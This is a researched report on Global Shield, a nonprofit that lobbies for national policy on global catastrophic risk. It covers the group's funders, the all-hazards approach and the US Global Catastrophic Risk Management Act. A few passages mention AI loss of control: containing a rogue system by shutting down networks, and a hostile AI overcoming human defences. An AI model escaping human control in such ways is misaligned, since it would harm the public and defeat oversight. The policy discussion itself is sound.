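# Global Shield: advocacy for national policy on global catastrophic risk

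## What Global Shield is, who runs it and who funds it

Global Shield is a nonprofit advocacy organization that presses governments to reduce global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of events that could seriously harm or set back human civilization on a global scale. It is based in Washington, D.C., and has an Australian arm and a campaign directed at NATO. It wants governments to prepare for all such dangers together, while many groups in the field work on only one, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It was active under its present name by September 2024. Its two known funders both have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The similarly named Global Shield against Climate Risks is a separate initiative that arranges disaster finance in advance for climate-vulnerable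 countries, as those countries' forum, CVF-V20, explains in *Global Shield against Climate Risks*.

### The basic terms

The Black Death helps to show the difference between a global catastrophe and a worse one that harms humanity's long-term potential. *Global catastrophic risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference guide, estimates that the plague killed about 10% of the world's population, equivalent to more than 800 million people today. Humanity recovered, and according to the entry, the plague had no obvious effect on that potential.

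Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be a clear example. Every existential catastrophe is also a global one, but some global catastrophes, such as the Black Death, are not existential. The line between them is blurred because a lesser disaster can set off a greater one. The same entry's example is climate change, which might raise political tensions and so hasten a nuclear or biological war. A global catastrophe can also deserve priority purely for the harm it does in the near term. This helps anyone lobbying a government, because a minister can want a plan for a disaster that kills a tenth of the population without holding any view about humanity's far future.

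All-hazards policy assesses, prevents and prepares for many kinds of catastrophe through shared plans and institutions. One example is a continuity of operations plan, which keeps essential government functions running during and after a disaster. It sets out who takes over if a department's leaders are dead or out of reach, and where staff will work if they cannot enter their building. Such a plan is useful after a nuclear strike, in a severe pandemic or during a long power failure. Hazard-specific policy addresses one source of risk. For example, a rule that makes DNA manufacturers screen their orders for dangerous pathogens may stop an engineered plague but would not help with a volcanic eruption. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, argues in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* that governments too often address one risk at a time and miss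 measures that would help with several.

Global Shield sets a lower threshold for catastrophe when it addresses a national government. Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025), which concerns the country's critical infrastructure law, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm Australia's security, economy or society and overwhelm its existing means of response. It lists the field's usual sources of such risk: nuclear conflict, severe climate change, pandemics, cyberattacks, and the misuse or malfunction of AI. But a cyberattack that shut down Australian banks and hospitals for a month could meet this definition without affecting the rest of the world. The narrower scale makes sense for a department whose responsibilities are national, but it means that "catastrophic" in the organization's papers can refer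 to either a national or a global disaster.

### An advocate among researchers

In Idealist's *Global Shield*, a listing on a website for nonprofit jobs and volunteering, the organization calls itself the world's first international advocacy organization devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge, one of its funders, repeats the claim in *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*. But international campaigns against nuclear weapons are decades old, and there has already been lobbying in Washington on catastrophic risk as a whole. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists a client that lobbied on the Senate and House bills for the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the law at the centre of Global Shield's later American campaign. Global Shield may still be the first group to lobby in several countries on every hazard,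 but that is a narrower claim than the one it makes.

Global Shield is easier to distinguish from a research institute such as GCRI. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference, founded GCRI in 2011 to connect scholarship with decision-makers in government and industry. It typically produces papers. An advocacy organization starts with a policy it wants a government to adopt and works to persuade the people who can adopt it. Global Shield has hired lobbyists, made written submissions to Australian government consultations, and brought members of Congress together with officials and researchers at a summit in Washington. It also does some research, but to support its advocacy, whereas research is a think tank's main output. Global Shield says on Idealist that policy research and development informs its advocacy, which it tailors to each country.

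Some evidence supports the view that the field needed more advocacy. *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on interviews with nine experts in global catastrophic risk policy and seven survey responses. Its main finding was that effective altruists overemphasize research compared with advocacy, even though governments are often the only bodies with the resources to deal with the problem. It also recommends choosing the target country carefully, because each offers different openings. The evidence is thin, because the experts all had some interest in effective altruism and, as the writer warns, do not represent policy experts in general. People who know policy work best may also be inclined to think it deserves a larger share of the money. Still, the post shows that some people close to Global Shield's future donors shared this complaint.

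### Origins, legal form and staff

Global Shield's newsletter appears to be older than its current name. In a mid-2026 directory entry, *Global Shield's Newsletter*, Reletter counts 69 issues and dates the newsletter's start to four years earlier. The entry's address refers to "GCR Policy", which looks like a former title. The latest issue listed is the May 2026 briefing. Issues have lately come out about once a month, and each is a digest of policy, news and research on catastrophic risk.

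A team was already at work before Global Shield launched. *Reducing global risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes a grant that let "the team" continue their work and launch the organization. Global Shield launched no later than September 2024, when it hosted its summit. Founders Pledge doesn't name any of the team's members, and the other funders' grant pages don't list a founder or chief executive.

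Global Shield's American operation seems to have had no legal existence of its own, at least for a time. Lobbying firms in the United States must register their clients with Congress, and the news organization ProPublica republishes the filings. The client name in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, Inc. (formerly known as Global Shield)* can hardly be literally true, because Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs is a charity that has existed since 1994, some thirty years before Global Shield launched. The University of Washington's *Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs* explains that the charity sponsors new nonprofit projects and handles their administration and finance, and that these projects "are not separate organizations". The lobbying firm probably first registered Global Shield as its client, then corrected the entry to name the charity as the legal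 client. This is an inference, since the filings never mention sponsorship, and the arrangement may have changed since.

If the inference is right, the organization would not file the public tax return that normally shows an American charity's income, spending, board and senior staff pay. Its finances would be included in the sponsor's totals. Its lobbying would also be restricted, because the sponsor, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, is a 501(c)(3), the tax category for public charities, and US law allows such a body to lobby only as a limited part of its activities.

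The same filings say more about the hired lobbyists than any public record does about the permanent staff. The firm is Navigators Global, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements*, and its stated subject is emergency planning and the management of global catastrophic risk. The registration sits in a list alongside others about spending bills for fiscal year 2025, which Congress took up in 2024, so the engagement probably began around the time of the launch. Four lobbyists appear on the filings:

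- Andy Keiser, a former chief of staff to Representative Mike Rogers of Michigan.
- Natalie Enclade, who directed individual and community preparedness at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and spent time on assignment to the Senate's homeland security committee.
- Nicholas Sadoski, who held external affairs jobs at the Pentagon and the State Department.
- Phil Anderson, for whom the filings show no earlier government post.

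ProPublica cautions that people on such a list may no longer be working for the client. Keiser, Enclade and Anderson also appear on the filings of the Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk, the group that lobbied on the 2022 bills. This overlap suggests that Global Shield hired people who already knew the law it wanted the government to carry out. It doesn't show that the two groups are one organization, because lobbyists serve many clients.

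Global Shield employee Jobe Solomon is its Director of NATO Policy, according to *Jobe Solomon*, a contributor's biography at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Solomon has worked for more than twenty years on security, defence policy and crisis response. At the Pentagon, Solomon held senior posts in the policy office, oversaw security cooperation programmes worth billions of dollars, and led a team working on NATO's eastern flank and support for Ukraine. Earlier jobs included disaster preparedness and humanitarian response in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Like two of the hired lobbyists, Solomon has worked in the American security and emergency bureaucracy, the kind of institution Global Shield is trying to persuade.

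The Australian arm was active by August 2025, the date of Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025). It calls itself an independent, non-profit policy advocacy organisation, and its submissions list the shared Global Shield website. "Independent" could mean free of government and party ties or legally separate from the American operation.

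### The money

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they earn from their companies, reports granting Global Shield $550,000 to meet "an urgent funding gap". The money came from six members and the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Founders Pledge doesn't date the grant, but it made Global Shield's launch possible, so it was probably made in 2024 or shortly before.

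The $550,000 was a large sum by the Fund's standards. In its first years the Fund took in $5.1 million and granted $2.1 million to twelve organizations and projects. Founders Pledge put $429,000 towards a forum at the US National Academy of Sciences on unofficial diplomacy between the great powers, and with other donors gave $300,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for work on AI competition between the United States and China. Global Shield received more than either of these projects. The split of its money between the Fund and the six members is not public.

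The larger backer is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommended two grants to Global Shield totalling $2.32 million over two years, for work starting in the United States and Australia. Most of the grants it recommends are paid for by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures describes a single grant of $2.17 million in almost the same words. This appears to be the larger of the two grants, which would make the other $150,000, though neither funder says so. If so, adding the $2.32 million and $2.17 million together would count the same money twice.

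On that reading, the known total is $2.87 million, about four-fifths of it given on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Spread evenly over two years, the two grants come to $1.16 million a year, which is enough for a small professional staff and some outside help but little compared with what an industry can spend on lobbying. Neither grant page is dated or lists a renewal. If the two years began around the launch, the money would have run out during 2026. Global Shield made two Australian submissions in the second half of 2025 and published newsletters into May 2026, but it is unclear who was funding it by then.

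Relying on so few donors is risky. Global Shield's team might have broken up before the launch if Founders Pledge had not rescued it. Laws take years to pass and longer to carry out, so a lobbying campaign that loses its funding after two years can lose most of its progress. The two funders also belong to the same intellectual circles, so both could leave at about the same time if opinion among effective altruists turned against this kind of work or towards spending everything on AI.

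Open Philanthropy, Global Shield's largest donor, files its support under two of its focus areas: potential risks from advanced AI, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. These categories are hazard-specific, while Global Shield's premise is that governments should stop working by hazard. The grants support advocacy on global catastrophic risk in general and don't require Global Shield to neglect nuclear war or volcanoes. But if Global Shield hopes for a renewal, it may have a reason to favor AI and biosecurity, since Open Philanthropy will probably look at those results first.

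Global Shield's funders are also the main source of information about it. Christian Ruhl, who manages the Fund at Founders Pledge, writes of looking for the best projects to support: "When these projects don't exist, we create them." The charity lists the creation of Global Shield among its own achievements, on a page that invites further donations. Because Founders Pledge has a stake in Global Shield's success, its account of what Global Shield has accomplished in Congress calls for more caution than its figures, which it is in a good position to know.

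## The case for covering all hazards together, and the objections

Governments usually divide responsibility for catastrophes among departments. A health ministry plans for pandemics, a defence ministry for nuclear war, and an energy regulator for solar storms. Global Shield wants plans and institutions that cover all these disasters together. Rumtin Sepasspour and Courtney Tee argued for the same change in an August 2024 article, and the newsletter of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) quotes their defence of "the slow, and at times boring work of risk governance".

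### Six tasks for a government

GCRpolicy, whose name is still in the address of Global Shield's newsletter, wanted major governments to have measures by 2030 to "understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to" these risks, according to P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy*. Recovery is a fifth task, and giving an office responsibility for the whole is a sixth. Global Shield's American campaign is mostly about assessment and planning, which the 2022 Act requires. Researchers outside the organization have proposed policies for the other tasks as well.

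Assessment comes first, because a government that studies each danger separately will struggle to compare them. Baum and Barrett, GCRI's founders, proposed assessing nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other catastrophic risks in one integrated study. Governments do this officially through national risk assessments, which can leave out the worst cases. Boyd and Wilson (2025) found that a draft New Zealand government briefing on long-term hazards concentrated on familiar local ones. They wanted it to include large-scale nuclear conflict, volcanic eruptions with global effects and bioengineered pandemics.

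Someone then has to take responsibility for the results, and Boyd and Wilson have suggested a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risk. Ordinary departments often do this work badly. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, lists slowness to adapt to new issues, a lack of technical expertise and failures of imagination. A commissioner would give parliament someone to question about these faults, but would not cure them.

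Most prevention is specific to one hazard. Arms control, for example, does nothing about volcanoes. But reducing the chance of war between great powers also reduces the chance of nuclear strikes, biological attacks and sabotage of power grids. GiveWell (2014), an American charity evaluator, listed reducing the likelihood of major conflicts among the measures that apply to multiple risks.

Preparation includes stockpiling food, fuel and medicine, setting up backup communications and rehearsing emergency plans. During the response, officials might ration food, convert paper mills and breweries to food production, or switch the power grid to manual control, as Ukraine did after Russian cyberattacks. Recovery includes restarting a failed grid and restoring trade. These examples come from *No Place to Hide?* by Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), a review of 152 documents on what makes countries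 resilient to global catastrophe. The review also recommends that countries agree in advance how they will keep trading after a catastrophe. A researcher quoted in Wild's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* thinks the chance of finding a good compromise once disaster has struck "seems slim".

### Different disasters, the same failures

Food is the clearest case for shared planning. Soot from a nuclear war or sulphur from a volcano would dim the sun and cut harvests. A long blackout would disrupt fertilizer production, storage and transport, and a deadly enough pandemic would keep farm workers and drivers at home. A country with stored grain and a plan for distributing it would be better off in all of these disasters.

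Sometimes the overlap is quite precise. A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse with three components. Jehn and colleagues explain that the second resembles a lightning strike and the third the disturbance from a solar storm. Protecting grid equipment against lightning and solar storms therefore gives some protection against the pulse too, although the first component still needs its own defences.

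Communications and government matter in every case because the other systems depend on them. Engineers need to talk to one another to restart a grid, and a stockpile is of little use if nobody has the authority to release it.

Catastrophes also share causes. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, traces them to geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement. Cremades (2026) describes a study that ranked emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk. Weak state capacity came second and cascading failures of the food system third, and nearly all of the top 15 depended on whether institutions could respond. Cremades argues that if governments tackle threats one at a time, new ones will keep arising from the same causes. That may be true, but it gives a minister little to act on, because no department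 can end geopolitical competition and few would want to end economic growth.

Planning around systems also helps protect against unforeseen hazards. At a European risk conference in May 2026, Christina Corbane of the European Commission's research centre urged planners to ask which vital functions could fail, whatever the cause. *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk* (Boyd, 2026) also describes AGILE, a project with EU and British funding that applies this idea. AGILE runs stress tests in nine case studies and looks for weak points that recur across unrelated threats.

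A further argument is that political interest in any one threat rises and falls. A pandemic budget that seemed essential in 2021 may look extravagant ten years later, but an office that covers all hazards has a reason to exist whichever threat is in the news. Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that it is probably easier to win political support for preparations that also help with common disasters such as hurricanes and droughts.

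However, sharing protection also creates a shared point of failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how safeguards that look independent can fail together because they depend on the same communications or institutions. If one national office coordinates the response to every hazard over one network, an attack on that network disables all of those responses. Local authorities would need supplies and radios they can use without the national office.

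### What the approach does about AI

In an all-hazards plan, AI matters largely because it could make other disasters more likely. *Systemic cascading and compound risks*, from ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on feeding people after catastrophes, warns that AI could heighten nuclear tensions and make bioweapons and large cyberattacks easier. The study that Cremades describes ranked the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems first, and five of its top 15 issues centred on AI. CSER's *Hazards with escalation potential* identifies climate change and AI as the two processes most able to create or amplify other hazards. Hospitals treating victims of an engineered plague would need the same beds and drugs whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

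Much of a society's capacity to cope with AI is therefore ordinary. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) presents a method for measuring that capacity and illustrates it with Australia. The indicators include hospital beds (2.5 per 1,000 people), internet use (97.1% of the population) and international scores for health security and cybersecurity. A planner worried about influenza or foreign hackers would collect many of the same numbers.

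Resilience could also help if people lost control of an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that containing such a system might itself do catastrophic harm, so leaders need confidence that the country could withstand it. If, hypothetically, the only way to stop a system were to shut down data centres and networks nationwide, a government with food reserves and a grid that can run in isolated sections could give that order sooner. The paper treats food as probably the easiest place to start, because the research already exists. It expresses doubt that existing government plans would work in a nationwide crisis, since continuity plans have to prepare for similar disruption under similar political constraints.

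All-hazards measures such as food reserves and backup radios don't make AI systems safer. They don't affect how developers test a model before release, who can halt a dangerous training run, or how well a company protects its software from theft. Hazard-specific laws address those matters. A rule requiring outside tests of the most capable models, for example, would apply to a few companies before an accident happened. A government can have both kinds of policy, but they compete for money, officials' time and space in the legislative calendar.

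### A worked comparison

An invented example shows what the choice turns on. Expected loss is the sum, over all hazards, of each one's probability (*p*) times its damage (*D*):

Expected loss = *p*₁*D*₁ + *p*₂*D*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*D*ₙ

Suppose the total loss from all hazards is 100 units. A shared measure, perhaps a national food reserve, cuts the loss from every hazard by 5%, saving 5 units. A specific measure of equal cost, perhaps a testing rule for AI developers, cuts the loss from one hazard by 20%. If that hazard accounts for 20 of the 100 units, the rule saves 4 units and the reserve is the better choice. If it accounts for 60, the rule saves 12 and is the better choice. Both measures save 5 units when the hazard accounts for 25.

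But this assumes the shared measure works against every hazard. A food reserve might do nothing about the worst AI disasters, and the last column of the table shows what it would save in that case.

| Loss from the one hazard | Specific measure saves | Shared measure saves if it works on everything | Shared measure saves if it fails against that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
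| 60 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

So the choice depends on how concentrated the risk is and how many hazards the shared measure helps with. Someone who believes AI accounts for most of the danger should put AI rules first. The case for buying the food reserve is stronger for someone who has no idea which hazard is the largest.

The case for covering all hazards together can also weaken over time. GCRI's *Resilience To Global Catastrophe* observes that a resilient civilization would collapse only in a narrow range of catastrophes, so work on the risk could focus on those. If shared measures succeed, the main hazards left will be those the measures cannot address, and additional funding should probably go to them.

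Nobody knows how much good comes from work across risks or from work on single risks. In its 2014 overview, GiveWell had no strong view on which does more, though it felt it understood single risks somewhat better. It described its investigation as cursory.

### Objections and replies

An office responsible for everything may spend its time on whatever is most familiar. Boyd saw something like this at the 2026 conference, where a UN disaster official asked the audience to name Europe's biggest threat and then argued that it was heat stress. Heat kills an estimated 489,000 people a year worldwide. Covid-19 had killed some 27 million by mid-2023, yet pandemics were not among the top five hazards in a 2025 UN assessment. One remedy is to write a severity threshold into the office's remit, so it can leave heatwaves and ordinary floods to others. That would not reassure someone who thinks AI is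 far more dangerous than volcanoes and fears that the office will give both equal time. Addressing that concern would require ranking the hazards in the joint assessment and budgeting accordingly.

*Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists post supporting legislation on catastrophic risk, anticipates the complaint that new assessments and plans are "unnecessary bureaucracy" and replies that the stakes are too high to take chances. That argument would justify almost any new agency. A better reply is that departments already write emergency plans, and one office could check them for conflicts, such as two departments counting on the same trucks. The office would need the power to make departments change their plans, because a committee that could only meet and report would be unnecessary bureaucracy.

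Preparedness also seems useless against extinction, since a grain reserve can't help if nobody survives. This matters most to people who accept an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which GiveWell quotes. Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because extinction also destroys the whole human future. On that view, most of the expected damage comes from the few hazards that could kill everyone, so preventing those specific hazards looks better than preparing for all hazards together.

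The reply is that extinction may come in stages. According to *Extinction of the human species*, many catastrophes are unlikely to kill everyone on their own, but a civilization weakened by one may be less able to withstand the next. Resilience could then prevent extinction by stopping the sequence early. This is a reasonable answer for a nuclear winter followed by a plague, but a weak one for a hostile AI that could overcome every human defence, because only prevention would work against it.

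There is little evidence about which resilience measures work, as the review by Jehn and colleagues shows. Its eight authors, including Matt Boyd of Adapt Research in New Zealand, started with 3,200 database records, kept 75 after screening and reading, and added 77 documents that experts suggested. They listed a factor if even one document linked it to resilience, whether the link rested on data, a model or theory. The list is therefore closer to a summary of what researchers believe than to a measurement of what works. Few studies have examined resilience to volcanic catastrophes, large cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, and the review's seven hazards did not include AI.

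The review also suggests that a shared measure may not help against every hazard. A large industrial base helps a country produce food under a darkened sky, but makes it more dependent on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable. Isolation keeps out disease, but also outside help. In the worked comparison, such factors would reduce the loss from some hazards and increase it from others. The abstract of the preprint, *No place to hide?*, recommended "a general all-hazards approach", but the published abstract omits the phrase. The review does identify factors with few such conflicts, including good governance, decentralization, planning for global catastrophes and resilient food production.

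The economic evidence is mixed even for disasters that happen every year. Lynch (2026), in *Economic Evidence for Proactive Management of Extreme Weather Disaster Risks*, reviewed 32 studies of whether measures against extreme weather were economically effective. Fifteen reached favourable conclusions, fifteen reached mixed or conditional ones, one was unfavourable and one was unclear. The results often depended on the site, the design and the modelling assumptions. With results this mixed for floods, where most of the research is, nobody should expect precise figures for nuclear winter.

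Covid-19 is the nearest thing to a real test. Among countries that are not islands, Boyd reports, better-prepared ones had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level. Some early comparisons had suggested that preparedness made no difference, but the result changed when Boyd and Wilson adjusted for age and used excess deaths instead of reported ones. On islands, the duration of border controls mattered most. Jehn and colleagues note that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on health security.

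Preparation seems to help, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one pandemic, which was far milder than the disasters Global Shield focuses on. Given these limits, the safest shared measures are those that are also useful in ordinary emergencies. Backup radios and food reserves, for example, help after a hurricane even if no global catastrophe occurs.

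## The US campaign and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

In December 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) wrote part of the all-hazards approach into US law. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess the worst threats to civilization together, and to plan how to meet Americans' basic needs if one of them strikes. Much of Global Shield's US campaign has aimed to get the government to carry out this law. The campaign has also sought a review of continuity plans, a requirement that Congress dropped from the original bill.

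### From a Senate bill to the defence act

Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 4488 on 23 June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate's homeland security committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so they were well placed to get the bill an early first vote. A House companion followed on 28 July, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a page from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. The House sponsors were Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat.

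The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved a revised version of the bill by voice vote on 3 August, with ten senators present. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), mentions the abuse of AI as one possible emerging risk. The report includes a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, which expected no direct spending and almost no effect on revenue. The office didn't estimate what agencies would spend to carry out the bill, and the final law provides no money for that work.

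S. 4488, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, reached the Senate calendar on 13 December 2022 and then stalled. LegiScan, a bill-tracking site, lists it as dead. On 23 December, a revised text became law as one title of the annual defence authorization act. Sponsors of small bills often attach them to the defence act because Congress passes one every year. Members had many other reasons to vote for the defence act, so its passage is weak evidence that Congress as a whole cared about catastrophic risk.

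### What Congress changed

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) put the President in charge. The enacted version, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, puts the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA in charge.

| Subject | S. 4488 as introduced | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The President sets up an interagency committee within 90 days | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator coordinate with other agencies |
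| Intelligence chief and head of the central bank | Both have representatives on the committee | Neither is among the officials the law lists |
| Frequency of the assessment | Once | Every ten years |
| Forecast of how the risk will change | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
| Secrecy of the assessment | Unclassified, with an optional classified annex | No rule |
| Review of continuity plans | Due 180 days after the assessment | None |
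| Plan for protecting civilians | A strategy due within a year | Annexes to existing plans, with no deadline |

The change in leadership weakened the law. A committee under the President could have settled a dispute between the Pentagon and the health department, but the Secretary of Homeland Security has no power over either. The 2022 Act states that it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, so it gives nobody the power to make departments change conflicting plans. However, the two officials it names already had staff and didn't have to wait for a President to form a committee.

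Leaving out the Director of National Intelligence is odd for an assessment that has to cover nuclear war and threats from new technology. The 2022 Act also omits the review of intelligence collection and early warning systems that the introduced bill called for.

The version that the Senate committee approved in August still included the President's interagency committee and the continuity review. Congress removed both when it added the bill to the defence act.

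### The duties and their deadlines

The assessment comes first. The Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate it with senior officials from across the government, including the Pentagon, NASA, the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency. The resulting report goes to four congressional committees. It must include:

- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
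- an analysis of the most worrying individual threats
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- an explanation of what limits the department's ability to assess the risk.

The Secretary must then add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, the standing plans for how federal agencies work together in a disaster. Each annex must contain a strategy for protecting civilians. In an ordinary hurricane, a governor asks Washington for help, and the military and neighbouring states may send trucks and crews. Under the U.S. Code, planners must instead assume that infrastructure has failed at several levels, that state and local governments are largely out of action, and that the military is fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much.

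FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise. The Secretary also has to send Congress recommendations for closing gaps in preparedness, and a report on the strategy and the exercise.

| Duty | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | Apparently missed: the supporting study came out in October 2024 |
| Annexes to the response plans | None | Unclear |
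| National exercise | One year after the annexes | Unclear |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | Unclear |
| Report on the strategy and exercise | One year after the exercise | Unclear |

Only the first duty has a fixed date. The exercise must follow within a year of the annexes, but the law sets no deadline for the annexes, so the department could postpone both indefinitely. This is probably the law's worst flaw. The bill as introduced would have avoided it by requiring the strategy within a year.

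FEMA has run large exercises for years, but on disasters smaller than a global catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* describes a 2018 exercise on a hurricane and a 2022 exercise on an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest. In both scenarios, most of the country could still have sent help. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise, on cybersecurity, because it was busy with Covid-19.

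### The RAND assessment

FEMA and Homeland Security's science directorate sought help with the first duty from a federally funded research centre run by RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. These hazards closely follow the examples in the 2022 Act, except that RAND lists AI separately, while the Act refers to "emerging technologies" in general.

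The researchers summarized existing knowledge about each hazard, describing what causes the risk, how uncertain the estimates are and whether the risk is likely to change in the next decade. They estimated likelihood and consequences "where feasible". That qualification matters a great deal for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so an estimate has to rest on judgement and argument. For natural hazards, researchers can use craters and telescope surveys to help estimate how often asteroids strike, and old ash deposits to do the same for eruptions.

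The report drew attention for not identifying climate change as an existential risk. Roger Pielke Jr. discussed this in *Global Existential Risks*, a November 2024 article hosted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He reads the report as treating the dangers of climate change as serious but local and regional. The lack of an existential label is less surprising given that the 2022 Act counts only human extinction as existential. But the claim that the dangers aren't global is harder to reconcile with the Act, which lists sudden and severe climate change among its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats.

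The study seems to cover only part of what Congress asked for. RAND's description mentions estimates for each hazard but no combined figure, and six hazards are not a comprehensive list. Gaps in the estimates would also make it harder to use the study to choose between shared measures and rules for AI, since that choice depends on AI's share of the total risk.

Some parts of the assessment will also go out of date faster than others. The law's next deadline is in December 2033, which is soon enough for supervolcanoes, whose danger barely changes from one century to the next, but much too late for AI. The 2022 Act also calls for proposals on how to assess the risk on an ongoing basis, so the department could update the AI part sooner.

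### The missing Homeland Security report

The law requires a report from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and RAND's study is not official department policy. Founders Pledge says the department based its own report to Congress on RAND's work, but gives no title or date for the department's report. Pielke describes the RAND study as a Homeland Security publication, which may mean that the department sent it to Congress with little added.

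The four committees may well have received a report that the public has never seen. S. 4488 would have required an unclassified assessment, but the 2022 Act does not. If the department waited for RAND's published study, it was at least ten months late.

### FEMA in 2025 and 2026

FEMA shares most of the 2022 Act's duties. In January 2025, on the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving FEMA in its current form and set up a council to review it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). At about the same time, he dismissed every member of the advisory council that Congress had created for the agency. The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

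In slides from May 2026, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) told its partners to expect FEMA's help "only for truly significant events". It also reported a smaller FEMA response force, leadership changes, delayed grants and 118 days of Homeland Security shutdowns, during which online training and reimbursements stopped.

Some of this could suit the 2022 Act. The slides list emerging threats and continuity of government among the review council's priorities, and a global catastrophe would count as a truly significant event. An agency that left smaller floods to the states might have more time for the worst cases. But the annexes still have to be written, and unsettled leadership and repeated shutdowns make that harder. The new expectation that states will handle their own disasters also doesn't help with these plans, which have to assume that state governments have stopped working.

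The reporting duty itself survives. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, still contains it.

### Who campaigned for the 2022 Act

Other people made the public case for the bill in 2022. Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, both former members of Congress, urged its passage that August in Breaking Defense (2022), a military news site. They argued that agencies were handling nuclear weapons, disease and new technology separately, with different priorities and resources, and that the government had never assessed these risks together. They also wanted the government to use such an assessment to review its continuity plans. The Federation of American Scientists supported the bill too, and its *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* covered what should follow an assessment.

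There is no public evidence that Global Shield's own staff helped pass the 2022 Act. Its co-founder and executive director, Jared Brown, cited the Act before a Senate committee in 2025 but did not claim a role in passing it. The known link is that Global Shield shares three lobbyists with the Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk, which lobbied on the 2022 bills. One of them, Andy Keiser, used to work for Mike Rogers of Michigan, who is probably the Rogers who co-wrote the 2022 article. These connections are not enough to credit Global Shield with the law.

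### The summit and the claim about RAND

Global Shield held a policy summit in September 2024 on implementing the law. Members of Congress met representatives of FEMA, RAND and other organizations, and also discussed what more Congress could do about catastrophic risk.

Founders Pledge has published two accounts of what followed. In one, it says only that RAND published its assessment after the summit. In the other, on a page asking for donations, it credits Global Shield with having "driven Congressional action, leading to RAND's assessment".

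The dates count heavily against the stronger version. Congress ordered the assessment in December 2022. RAND announced the finished study in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, less than two months after the summit. The study's title page lists nineteen people, who can hardly have started and finished it in that time.

The contract also supports this. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives its task order number as 70RSAT23FR0000099. In federal contract numbers of this form, the two digits after the office code, here 23, normally stand for the fiscal year, so the department probably placed the order by the end of September 2023, a year before the summit.

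The summit may have helped the study find readers in Congress, since it brought RAND and legislators together just before publication. It is less plausible that members of Global Shield's team influenced the decision to commission the study by pressing the department in 2023, before the organization launched. Founders Pledge describes no such effort, and the department already had a legal deadline to meet.

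### The review of continuity plans

The continuity review is more likely to be a real achievement. Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield worked with Congress to mandate a new review of whether the government's continuity of operations plans are adequate, and calls the current plans outdated.

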